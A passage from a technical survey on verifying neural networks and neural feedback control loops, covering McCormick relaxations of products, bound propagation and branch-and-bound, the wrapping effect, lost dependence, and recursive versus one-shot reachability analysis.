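In their 2020 work on Transformers, Shi and colleagues chose the planes that leave the least volume between plane and product. They reason that the best lower plane must touch the surface $w = xy$ somewhere, since otherwise it could be raised. The difference between the product and a plane has no minimum in the interior of the box, so a plane that is valid at the four corners is valid everywhere. Checking the possible touching points leaves two planes on each side, which are the McCormick inequalities, and both enclose the same volume. The rule they adopt is

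$$x_L\,y + y_L\,x - x_L y_L \;\le\; xy \;\le\; x_L\,y + y_U\,x - x_L y_U.$$

A shorter argument gives the same answer. The mean height of a plane over a box is its height at the centre, which is also the average of its heights at any two opposite corners. A lower plane cannot exceed the product at $(x_L, y_U)$ or at $(x_U, y_L)$, so its mean height is at most $(x_L y_U + x_U y_L)/2$. Both McCormick lower planes equal the product at these two corners, so they and every weighted average of them reach this limit.

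On the unit square, with $s$ and $t$ as the factors, the candidates compare as follows:

| Lower bound on $st$ | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 1/4 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| $s + t - 1$ | 1/4 | 1, at (0, 0) |
| Their average, $(s+t-1)/2$ | 1/4 | 1/2, at (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Both planes together | 1/12 | 1/4, at the centre |

The gap between the product and the plane $0$ is $st$, which has mean $1/4$. Keeping only one plane triples the envelope's mean gap and makes its largest gap two to four times as big. On a general box, these gaps scale with $\Delta x\,\Delta y$, so a single plane still converges at second order, as the envelope does, but with a larger constant.

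The closed-form planes take a small, fixed amount of computation per product, whereas an earlier method searched for each plane by gradient descent. This difference matters in Transformers because their attention layers contain very many products. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) adapted the approach to multiplication layers in networks that classify 3D point clouds.

Shi and colleagues tested their method on small sentiment classifiers. They computed a radius, in Euclidean distance, within which moving one word's numerical representation provably would not change the classification. They compared this certified radius with the distance to the nearest word that did change the classification when substituted, which is an upper limit on the true radius. The figures below are averages over ten restaurant and business reviews from the Yelp dataset.

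| Transformer layers | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear bounds are far better than intervals at every depth, but both get worse as layers are added. With linear bounds, the certified radius falls from about half of the upper limit with one layer to 7% of it with three.

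The direction of substitution also affects tightness. A forward pass writes each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs as it goes, and errors add up in proportion to the absolute values of the weights. A backward pass keeps the signs of the weights, so some errors cancel. On smaller Yelp models, a forward pass certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, and a backward pass certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. Going forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest gave 0.946 in 26 seconds.

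Design choices in the network can matter more than either. Standard Transformers divide by a standard deviation in their normalisation layers. The verifier bounds this quotient as a product with a reciprocal, whose upper bound becomes very large when the denominator may be close to zero. When Shi and colleagues removed the division from a one-layer model, the average certified radius rose from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.5%. Designers of controllers with gates or attention could make a similar trade.

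### Why the locally best plane can give a poor final bound

In the worked example, the upper bound $p \le u$ came from the rule above with $u$ as the first factor. If the code multiplies $g$ by $u$ instead, the same rule gives

$$p \le g + 0.5u - 0.5.$$

This plane encloses the same volume. Substituting it gives $x^+ \ge 0.75x - g + 0.25$, whose minimum over the input box is −1.5 instead of −1. So the order in which a programmer writes the two factors changes the verified range.

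Volume weights every point of the box equally, but the final bound depends only on the plane's height at the worst corner of the input box. Here that corner is $x = -1$, $g = 1$, where the upper bound on $u$ is 0. The plane $p \le u$ is exact there, while the other plane is 0.5 too high.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, therefore let the verifier choose the plane. Their method, GenBaB, gives the lower bound of each product a mixing parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

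$$xy \ge \lambda\,(x_L\,y + y_L\,x - x_L y_L) + (1-\lambda)\,(x_U\,y + y_U\,x - x_U y_U).$$

A separate parameter mixes the two upper planes. Any weighted average of two valid bounds is also valid, so the verifier can adjust the parameters to improve the final bound, as it already does with the slope of the lower line at each unstable ReLU. The volume between the lower and upper planes is the same for every $\lambda$, so minimising volume cannot determine which value to use.

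The choice of $\lambda$ makes a large difference when both factors can change sign. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie in $[-1,1]$, where the smallest product is −1. The two lower planes are $-x-y-1$ and $x+y-1$, and each falls to −3 at one corner, so either plane alone gives a worse bound than interval arithmetic, which gives −1. Setting $\lambda = 1/2$ averages the planes, which cancels the variables and gives the exact lower bound of −1.

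The best $\lambda$ depends on what the verifier is bounding. For $xy + x + y$ on the same box, the true minimum is again −1. The plane $-x-y-1$ alone gives this minimum exactly, while the average of the two planes gives −3. For a closed loop with four state variables, the verifier computes eight bounds at each step, and each may need its own parameters.

### Comparison with a linear program

A linear program can keep all four McCormick inequalities for each product and all three triangle inequalities for each unstable ReLU. In the worked example, it returns $[-1, 0.5]$ without requiring a choice of planes. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues) explains that, for ReLU networks, propagation solves the same kind of linear program after dropping some inequalities, so that each variable has one lower and one upper bound. The backward pass then eliminates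 the variables one at a time, and the sign of each variable's coefficient determines which bound is used. The same elimination works for products because their bounds are linear too.

The full program therefore never gives a looser bound than propagation that uses planes from the same ranges. For a single product, tuning $\lambda$ makes the two bounds equal. The program minimises an expression that contains the higher of the two lower planes. By the minimax theorem, this minimum equals the best value obtainable from a weighted average of the planes, provided the rest of the relaxation is the same, so no plane outside these averages can tighten the bound.

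Propagation is faster than solving a linear program. It computes each bound through a series of substitutions, which graphics processors handle well in large batches. A linear program has variables and constraints for every neuron, and the solver has to solve for each new objective separately. Tuning the parameters in propagation takes repeated passes, which reduces the speed advantage.

Both approaches have limited precision when they relax each operation separately. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, who study ReLUs rather than products, describe how the triangle relaxation limits the precision of such methods on ReLU networks. They overcome this limit by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Their fast propagation method verified more cases than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

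### Splitting inside the network

If the tuned bounds are still too loose to verify the property, GenBaB picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation, splits that neuron's range in two, and bounds each half separately. It discards every piece it can verify and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or time runs out. Trying each candidate split in full would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the gain from each using linear bounds saved from the first pass.

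The verifier takes the split point from a precomputed table of points that minimise the total volume between the lower and upper bounds on the two sides. For a lone product, the best split is the midpoint. The volume over a box is $(\Delta x\,\Delta y)^2/2$, so cutting $x$ at a fraction $f$ of its range multiplies the total by $f^2 + (1-f)^2$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. Other points can be better when the same neuron also feeds a different operation. For example, in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, one internal signal enters both a multiplication and a tanh. The table for two-input operations takes 800 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for one-input operations. Building it for an LSTM took about 13 minutes, but a verifier can reuse it for every query on the same model.

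Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on three kinds of model with products. The LSTMs and vision transformers classify images, and the task was to prove that small changes to every pixel do not change the label. The third model produces an operating plan for a power grid, and the verifier must check physical constraints that contain products and sines. These products are outside the neural network, as they are in a vehicle model. The table gives the number of verified cases, out of at most 100 for each image model and out of 23 for the power grid.

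| Model | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB | Cases with no known counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST digits | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, 32 units, CIFAR-10 photos | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, 64 units, CIFAR-10 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
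| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power grid | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

The starting numbers on CIFAR-10 are low partly because Shi and colleagues removed every case that basic linear bound propagation could already prove. Even so, the table contains little evidence that splitting the factors of products helps much. On the vision transformers, nearly all of the gain comes from splitting ReLUs, and splitting the other operations adds one or two cases. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, GenBaB adds between two and five cases and leaves at least 80 of the 100 CIFAR-10 cases open. The experiments do not compare fixed planes with adjustable ones, so the contribution of the mixing parameter is unknown.

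Results were better for sines, which vehicle models also contain. On a small network with sine activations, GenBaB verified 60 of 100 cases, up from 4 without splitting. It verified 9 when it used an older rule to choose the neuron and always split at the midpoint. The new selection rule raised this to 56, and the precomputed split points raised it to 60.

All of these image tests used small input regions, with each CIFAR-10 pixel changing by at most 1/255 of its range. The state region of a feedback loop can grow much wider, and splitting neurons inside the network does not shrink it. A different remedy is to split the closed-loop states.

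### How a wide region loosens the controller

A wide box of states loosens the bounds on the network as well as those on the products in the plant's dynamics. As the box grows, more ReLUs become unstable, and each unstable one has a wider input range.

Consider a controller that depends on one state variable, with neurons that switch on at evenly spaced points, $d$ of them per unit of state. Let each neuron add its output to the control with weight 1. A state interval of width $w$ then contains about $dw$ switching points. Adding up the triangle gaps of these neurons gives a largest total gap above the true control of about

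$$\frac{d\,w^2}{8}.$$

Doubling the width makes twice as many neurons unstable and doubles their typical gap, so the total error quadruples. Once all the neurons are unstable, only their gaps grow, so the total error increases roughly in proportion to the width.

The looser control bounds then widen the box for the next product. If the plant multiplies a state variable by the control, the box widens within the same step, because the control's range is one of its sides. In the unicycle, the box widens one step later, because the controls first change the speed and heading.

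Suppose the unicycle's speed and heading both have ranges of width 0.01, as in the benchmark's initial set, and the verifier's range for each control is too wide by 0.05 at each end. After a time step of 0.2, this error adds 0.02 to the width of both speed and heading, making each range three times as wide as it would be otherwise. The McCormick gap for speed times cosine then grows about ninefold, from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$. The gap is still small, but the wider box is also the network's input at the next step, where it can make more neurons unstable.

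### Error against depth and radius

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, studied how far a relaxed network can stray from the original. They report that the error grows exponentially with the number of layers and linearly with the radius of the input region. Their analysis covers feedforward ReLU networks under the triangle relaxation, with ranges for the neurons from interval arithmetic. It does not cover products or closed loops. (They also call such relaxations "complete but unsound", which reverses the usual meaning of the two words.)

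The worst-case error is the largest distance, over all inputs in the region, between the true output and any relaxed output for the same input. Setting every unstable neuron to the upper line of its triangle gives a lower bound on this error. That line has slope $q = u/(u-l)$ when the neuron's input ranges from $l$ to $u$. The network then becomes a single linear function, which makes its error easy to track. Each layer adds an offset, and every later layer multiplies that offset by its weights times its values of $q$. An offset from the first of $L$ layers is multiplied this way $L-1$ times.

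With one neuron per layer, a weight of 3 and $q = 1/2$ throughout, each layer multiplies earlier errors by 1.5, so nine layers multiply them by about 38. With a weight of 1, each layer halves earlier errors, so they shrink toward zero. Papamichail and colleagues derive exponential growth when every weight times its $q$ has magnitude at least 1. This condition does not guarantee growth in wider networks, because positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, a two-by-two matrix whose rows are both $(1, -1)$ gives zero when multiplied by itself.

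The experiment on depth used 30 random networks, each with one more layer than the last, between 2 and 100 neurons per layer, and weights drawn from $[-1,1]$. For an input radius of 0.025, the average distance between original and relaxed outputs grew exponentially. It also grew as a share of the interval bound on the output, so the outputs' own growth does not explain it. Since $q$ is at most 1, no weight times its $q$ exceeds 1 in these networks, so the growth occurred outside the stated condition, probably because each neuron sums errors from many others. There is also some doubt about the averages, because the test inputs are described as drawn from $[-1,1]$ in each coordinate, far beyond the region where the relaxation is valid.

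The evidence for linear growth with radius is an average over samples, not a worst-case theorem. It comes from two small image classifiers, one with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and one with two hidden layers of 64 and 32. Papamichail and colleagues increased the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At such large radii most neurons are probably unstable, so one would expect linear growth from the triangle relaxation. Because a product's gap grows quadratically, the linear trend should not be extrapolated to a loop whose plant multiplies state variables.

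## Why does looseness compound over many control steps?

Recursive analysis bounds one control step at a time and uses each computed set as the starting set for the next step. If looseness adds unreachable states to the set, the next step treats them as real, and they widen the ranges of the network's inputs and of the factors in every product. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that repeating the one-step calculation can therefore give a coarse result. The excess has three causes:

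- Relaxation gaps: within a step, the bounds on a product or a neuron allow values that the true function never takes.
- The wrapping effect: the verifier encloses the next set in a simple shape, such as a box, and carries the box's extra corners forward.
- Lost dependence: the verifier bounds the control separately from the state, and so pairs states with controls that the network never outputs there.

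The McCormick envelope causes only relaxation gaps. Wrapping and lost dependence also occur in linear systems with no products, so tighter bounds on products cannot remove them.

### Wrapping

Looseness can compound even when there is nothing to relax, if the reachable set is enclosed in a box at every step. Consider a plant with two state variables and no control that rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step. If the initial set is the square $[-1,1]^2$, the true set after one step is that square rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $[-\sqrt2, \sqrt2]^2$. The next step rotates this larger box, which again needs a box $\sqrt2$ times as wide. After eight steps, the true set has rotated back to the initial square, but the computed box is $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ times as wide and has 256 times the area.

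Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, uses this rotation as an example and stresses that wrapping can be completely unrelated to a system's stability. If a linear map $T$ acts $n$ times and the verifier uses a cube centred on the origin at each step, the computed radius can exceed the true one by a factor of

$$\frac{\|T\|^n}{\|T^n\|},$$

where $\|T\|$ is the largest factor by which $T$ can stretch the cube's radius. The numerator multiplies the worst stretch of every single step, while the denominator is the worst stretch of all $n$ steps together. A rotation never stretches the same direction twice in a row, so the two can differ enormously.

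For general boxes, a linear plant $x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + b$ with $b$ in a fixed box gives the width recursion

$$w(t+1) = |A|\,w(t) + w_b,$$

where $w$ lists the widths of the state variables, $w_b$ lists the widths of $b$, and $|A|$ replaces every entry of $A$ by its absolute value. Negative entries of $A$ can make contributions cancel in the true system, but widths only add. The true system settles down if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For the computed widths to stay bounded, the spectral radius of $|A|$ must generally be below 1, which is a stricter requirement.

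Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives an example where the two conditions disagree. Each new value of a signal filter is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a bounded input. The spectral radius of $A$ is about 0.95, and the simulated signal settles near 14. The spectral radius of $|A|$ is about 2.21, so the computed width soon more than doubles at every step:

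| Step | Computed width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 117 |
| 20 | $3.2\times10^5$ |
| 50 | $6.7\times10^{15}$ |
| 100 | $1.1\times10^{33}$ |

When Revol instead ran the filter once for each pairing of an extreme starting value with an extreme constant input, the results stayed within about 1% of one another over the first ten steps.

Uncertain entries in $A$ widen the computed intervals further, because each one multiplies an uncertain state. In preliminary experiments, Revol gave the entries intervals whose widths were about a thousandth of the entries' magnitudes. In fewer than five steps, the computed widths were millions of times larger than with exact entries.

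### Lost dependence

The loop $x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,u$ with $u = -x$, for which interval arithmetic already gave too wide a range after one step, isolates this cause. The reachable set is itself an interval, so there is no wrapping, and the range of the control is also exact. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the true width after ten steps is about 0.002, but interval arithmetic gives about 115.

For a plant $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u$ with $u = -kx$, the true width of the state set changes by a factor of $|a - bk|$ per step. If the analysis bounds the control separately from the state, the computed width changes by a factor of $|a| + |bk|$, because the control's range adds to the width whether the control pushes the state outwards or inwards. Increasing the feedback gain $k$ therefore makes the computed set larger even when it makes the real loop settle faster.

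*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses the term "dependency problem" for errors caused by repeated variables, like the one in the interval bound on $x(1-x)$. Everett, Habibi and colleagues point out in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) that applying both extreme controls at every state is excessively conservative, because a real controller would not output both at the same state. Their method instead substitutes linear bounds on the network into the plant. In the example above, both bounds can be $-x$, and the substitution gives the exact result $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t)$.

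Keeping this dependence need not take much computation. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares three ways to bound the control in a continuous-time car model whose position changes with speed times the cosine of an angle. In continuous time, how fast a face of the box must move depends only on the states on that face. The "global" version ignores this and uses the network's output range over the whole box. The "local" version analyses the network again for every face, so four state variables require eight analyses per integration step. The "hybrid" version computes linear bounds on the network's output once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face.

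For ReLU networks, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the local sets lie inside the hybrid sets, which lie inside the global ones. In the car experiment, the local and hybrid sets were close in size and much smaller than the global sets. The hybrid version took about as long as the global one, and the local version was much slower.

Even with bounds on each face, a verifier can lose cancellations between different state variables. Suppose the plant makes $y$ rise at a rate equal to $x$ and the controller makes it fall at the same rate, so the two effects cancel exactly. If the verifier bounds each effect separately, an interval of width 1 for $x$ makes the computed interval for $y$ widen at a rate of 2. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) avoids this for linear plants by adding the plant's and controller's coefficients before separating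 the sums by sign.

Akinwande and colleagues list immrax and CROWN-Reach among the recent tools that still treat the two parts separately. This lets them handle larger networks, but they must then work with two different kinds of bounds.

All these techniques preserve dependence within one step. If the verifier then encloses the result in a new box, it loses relations such as the one between the car's new position and speed. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) attributes the compounding error of recursive analysis to such enclosures, which replace an intermediate set with one that has a fixed number of flat faces. A one-shot analysis, which bounds several steps as a single function, can avoid this replacement but has to handle a larger problem.

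### A model of the growing width

A one-variable recursion illustrates how the three causes act together. Let $w(t)$ be a typical width of the computed box at step $t$, and suppose that

$$w(t+1) = a\,w(t) + c\,w(t)^2.$$

The coefficient $a$ covers the effects proportional to the width, which are the true stretching or shrinking of the set, wrapping, and lost dependence. The coefficient $c$ covers the relaxation gaps that grow with the square of the width. If a plant adds the product of two state variables to the state and both variables have width $w$, the McCormick envelope is loose by up to $w^2/4$ on each side. The two gaps add at most $w^2/2$ to the width, so $c = 0.5$.

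This model is simplified. A real box has a different width for each variable, the coefficients change from step to step, and the envelope's full gap applies only at the centre of the box. The network's error also stops growing quadratically once nearly all its neurons are unstable. Both kinds of growth do appear in practice, though. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) reports that its enclosures have a remainder term containing the square of the control interval's width, and that the gap from relaxing a neural network also grows with that width.

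The width shrinks when $a + c\,w < 1$. For $a < 1$ the threshold is therefore

$$w^* = \frac{1-a}{c}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2. A box that starts narrower than this shrinks towards zero, and a box that starts wider grows without limit:

| Step | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3, no product gap ($c=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
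| 5 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.418 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.200 | 0.930 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.036 | 0.200 | 58.7 | 0.062 |

The box that starts at 0.3 grows by only 5% in the first step. It takes ten steps to triple in width, then grows by a factor of more than 60 over the next five. The bounds can therefore look stable in a short test run even though they become useless a few steps later.

If $a$ is 1 or more, no positive threshold exists and every box grows. With $a = 1.1$ and no quadratic term, a box grows a hundredfold in about 48 steps, since $\ln 100/\ln 1.1 \approx 48.3$. It grows eightfold in about 22 steps, and eightfold is the most that the unicycle benchmark allows for $y$ over its 50 steps.

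Disturbances add a constant $d$ to the width at every step:

$$w(t+1) = a\,w(t) + c\,w(t)^2 + d.$$

For the width to stay constant, $c\,w^2 - (1-a)\,w + d$ must equal zero, which happens at

$$w_\pm = \frac{(1-a) \pm \sqrt{(1-a)^2 - 4cd}}{2c}.$$

The width stays bounded for all time if $a < 1$, $4cd \le (1-a)^2$, and the initial width is at most $w_+$. If the initial width is below $w_+$, the width converges to $w_-$. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, the largest tolerable disturbance is $d = 0.005$. Raising $d$ from 0 to 0.004 lowers the threshold $w_+$ from 0.2 to about 0.145, and boxes that start below this threshold settle at a width of about 0.055.

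At $d = 0.006$ the box grows without limit even if it starts as a single point. But it grows slowly at first, and its width is still just below 0.1 after 50 steps. These bounds could support a proof over 50 steps but not one for all time.

For continuous-time loops, *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) derives rigorous bounds on the accuracy of interval sets. It uses contraction theory, which studies how quickly neighbouring trajectories converge.

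### Why a stable controller can remain unprovable

A controller can bring every trajectory to its goal while the verifier's result stays inconclusive. The last two columns of the first table in the previous subsection show one way this happens. If the true width falls by 10% per step, a set that starts with width 0.3 has width 0.062 after 15 steps, while the computed box has width 58.7. Simulations will find no violation because none exists, but the computed box overlaps almost any unsafe region and is too wide to fit inside any reasonable goal set.

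In this case the cause is the initial width. Splitting the initial set into two boxes of width 0.15 would put both below the threshold of 0.2. When wrapping or lost dependence raises $a$ above 1, narrower boxes only delay the failure. At $a = 1.1$, halving the initial width delays it by about seven steps. Revol's filter is an example, since its computed widths diverge from any starting box. A tighter envelope for products does not help there either, because the filter contains no products.

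The unicycle's initial box has widths of 0.01 to 0.05, so the product gap, which is quadratic in the width, is tiny at first. Early on, whether the proof can reach step 50 depends on the terms proportional to the width. If those terms make the box grow, the product gap becomes important later, when the box may already be close to exceeding the goal.

### Why shorter time steps need not help

The unicycle's position update multiplies the product gap by the step length $\delta$. Halving $\delta$ therefore halves the gap added at each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total over a fixed time is about the same for boxes of a given width.

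Shorter steps can make wrapping worse. If a plant rotates the state through one full circle in a fixed time, a box must widen by a factor of $\cos\phi + \sin\phi$ after a turn of $\phi$, for angles up to 90 degrees.

| Steps per full turn | Angle per step | Computed width ÷ true width after one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 178 |
| 64 | 5.625° | 300 |

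Rotating a square one full turn about its center in equal steps, and enclosing the result in an axis-aligned square after each step, enlarges its sides by a factor that approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the steps get shorter. Four steps cause no error because a quarter turn maps a square onto itself.

Error from ignoring the dependence of $u$ on $x$ compounds in a similar way. For $x(t+1) = x(t) + \delta u$ with $u = -x$ and a step length of $\delta$ seconds, bounding $x$ and $u$ separately makes the computed width grow by a factor of $1+\delta$ per step, even though the true set shrinks for each step length considered here. Over five seconds, the computed width grows 58-fold with steps of 0.5 seconds, 117-fold with steps of 0.1 seconds, and 145-fold with steps of 0.01 seconds.

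Enclosing the set in a box less often can work better. Revol tests a method that computes a new box only every $k$ steps, with $k$ large enough that the spectral radius of $|A^k|$ is below 1. The box widths then converge, even though they diverge when a new box is computed at every step.

Shorter integration steps help when the verifier must cover the motion between sampling instants. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) encloses all states that a continuous-time plant visits during a control period. A single box for the whole period must contain every state from start to end, so it also includes many unreachable states. The method therefore divides the period into several integration steps and gives each its own box. The control stays constant during the period, so the extra steps need no further analysis of the network. However, each intermediate box becomes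 the starting set for the next integration step, so wrapping can still accumulate.

### Measured growth in a rover model

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) contains one of the few published comparisons of computed set sizes at several horizons for the same neural feedback loop. Its framework, RoVer-CoRe, solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states to give each grid point a safety value, which is positive if the system stays clear of the obstacle under the worst allowed errors. Because the grid stays fixed, the method does not enclose a moving set in a new shape at every step.

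Lin and colleagues compared it with NNV 2.0, an established toolbox that propagates sets. They tested both on a rover with two position variables and a heading, driving at a constant 1 metre per second. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steered the rover past a circular obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The network received position estimates with errors of up to 0.5 metres in each direction and a heading estimate with an error of up to 0.1 radians.

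Both tools computed the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. NNV ran the dynamics backwards from the obstacle. Lin and colleagues divided its initial set into 100 slices by heading and, following the toolbox's documented procedure, enclosed the result in a box at each step. The first four columns of the table below are theirs. The last column is the ratio of the two tubes' volumes after subtracting the obstacle's volume, about 19.7, from each.

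| Horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe volume (m²·rad) | NNV volume (m²·rad) | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's, and Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect. However, the ratio shows no upward trend when states inside the obstacle are excluded. Those states belong to both tubes at every horizon and make up most of RoVer-CoRe's volume at 0.5 seconds. The excess volume grows from about 24 to 250 m²·rad, but roughly in proportion to the tube itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that set propagation was much looser on this problem, but weak evidence that its relative error compounded over these horizons.

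When Lin and colleagues had NNV propagate its set elements independently instead of enclosing them in a box at each step, the ratio at 1 second fell from 2.38 to 2.04. This removed about a quarter of the excess volume, so most of the excess did not come from the box. Beyond about 1 second, this configuration became intractable because the number of set elements grew exponentially.

The rover's speed is fixed, so its velocity contains the cosine and sine of an uncertain heading but no product of two uncertain state variables. The ratios therefore do not measure the looseness that McCormick envelopes add. They also do not measure how far the computed sets are from the true set, because RoVer-CoRe uses relaxed bounds on the network's output and a finite grid introduces numerical errors. Volume is also an imperfect measure for safety proofs. As Kühn notes, a long, thin set can have a large radius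 and almost no volume, and a proof can fail because the set extends too far in one direction.

The grid method was also faster on this problem, taking about 27 seconds on one graphics processor, while NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The grid had 100 points per state variable, or one million in total. At the same resolution, a grid for the unicycle, which has four state variables, would need 100 million points, and one for a 17-variable quadrotor would need $10^{34}$.

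## Is it tighter to analyse many steps at once?

One-shot analysis bounds the state at step $t$ directly as a function of the initial state, which avoids the intermediate boxes of recursive analysis. For many verifiers, the resulting bounds are never looser than the recursive ones, but the verifier still needs a range for the factors of every product computed up to step $t$.

### Two definitions and a two-step example

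Let $P(f, X)$ be any sound method that encloses the outputs of a function $f$ over an input set $X$ in a fixed type of shape, such as a box. With initial set $I$ and disturbance set $E$, the recursive sets are

$$\hat R_0 = I,\qquad \hat R_{t+1} = P\big(f,\ \hat R_t \times E\big),$$

and the one-shot sets are

$$\hat R_t = P\big(f^{(t)},\ I \times E^t\big),$$

where $f^{(t)}$ applies the closed-loop step $t$ times in a row, with a separate disturbance each time.

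Consider a loop with two state variables, $x$ and $g$. At each step the plant multiplies $x$ by $g$, and the network computes the next $g$ from the current $x$:

$$x(t+1) = g(t)\,x(t),\qquad g(t+1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x(t)).$$

Let $x$ start anywhere in $[0,1]$ and let $g$ start at 1. After one step, $x(1) = x(0)$ and $g(1) = 1 - x(0)$, so the reachable set is a line segment. After two steps, $x(2) = x(0)\,(1 - x(0))$, which lies between 0 and 0.25.

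Recursive analysis encloses the segment in the box $[0,1]^2$. The product of the two variables ranges from 0 to 1 over that box, so the analysis returns $[0,1]$ for $x(2)$.

One-shot analysis keeps $x(0)$ as the variable but still has to relax the second product. The McCormick inequalities over $[0,1]^2$, $x(2) \le x(1)$ and $x(2) \le g(1)$, give an upper bound of 0.5, as they did for $x(1-x)$ earlier. The lower bound is 0.

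A verifier that keeps only one upper plane may not get a tighter bound by analysing many steps at once. If it keeps only $x(2) \le x(1)$, the upper bound stays at 1, while averaging the two planes gives an upper bound of 0.5.

### When one-shot bounds are never looser

Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot sets always lie inside the recursive ones if the verifier is "separable". A separable verifier bounds the output by solving an optimisation problem in which each operation has its own group of constraints and no two groups share auxiliary variables. The exact mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network is separable because each on/off variable belongs to one neuron. Linear programs with the triangle relaxation are also separable, as is backward linear bound propagation, which solves a linear program implicitly.

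The proof compares the feasible points of two problems. Let $S_1$ be the constraints that link $x_0$ to $x_1$, let $S_2$ be those that link $x_1$ to $x_2$, and let $J(x_2)$ be the quantity to minimise, for example one coordinate of $x_2$. Recursive analysis first computes a box $\hat R_1$ around every $x_1$ that $S_1$ allows. It then lets $x_1$ be any point of that box. In any solution of the one-shot problem, $x_1$ satisfies $S_1$ and therefore lies in $\hat R_1$, so the same $x_1$ and $x_2$ also solve the recursive problem. The recursive minimum runs over at least as many points and cannot be higher:

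$$\min_{\substack{x_1 \in \hat R_1\\ (x_1,x_2)\in S_2}} J(x_2)\ \le\ \min_{\substack{x_0 \in I,\ (x_0,x_1)\in S_1\\ (x_1,x_2)\in S_2}} J(x_2).$$

Repeating the argument for each intermediate state covers any horizon.

The two problems differ only in the shape around $x_1$, so giving that shape more flat faces should bring their results closer. Chen and colleagues saw this on a network trained to imitate the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. The results of the two analyses were closer when the shapes had eight faces instead of four.

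Their counterexample uses the same oscillator model. The one-shot boxes were tighter than the recursive ones with backward propagation, but looser within two steps with forward propagation. Chen and colleagues could not identify any separable optimisation problem that the forward method solves, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A small example shows how forward propagation can lose by continuing through a step boundary. Suppose a network first makes two copies of its input, $p = x$ and $q = x$, and then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2p - q)$, which is just $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The input starts in $[-1,1]$, and the verifier uses 0 as the lower bound on an unstable neuron. After one step it has

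$$0 \le x_1 \le 0.5x_0 + 0.5.$$

Recursive analysis now treats $x_1$ as a fresh variable in $[0,1]$. Both copies equal $x_1$ exactly, so $2p - q = x_1$, the neuron is always on, and $x_2$ lies in $[0,1]$, which is its true range.

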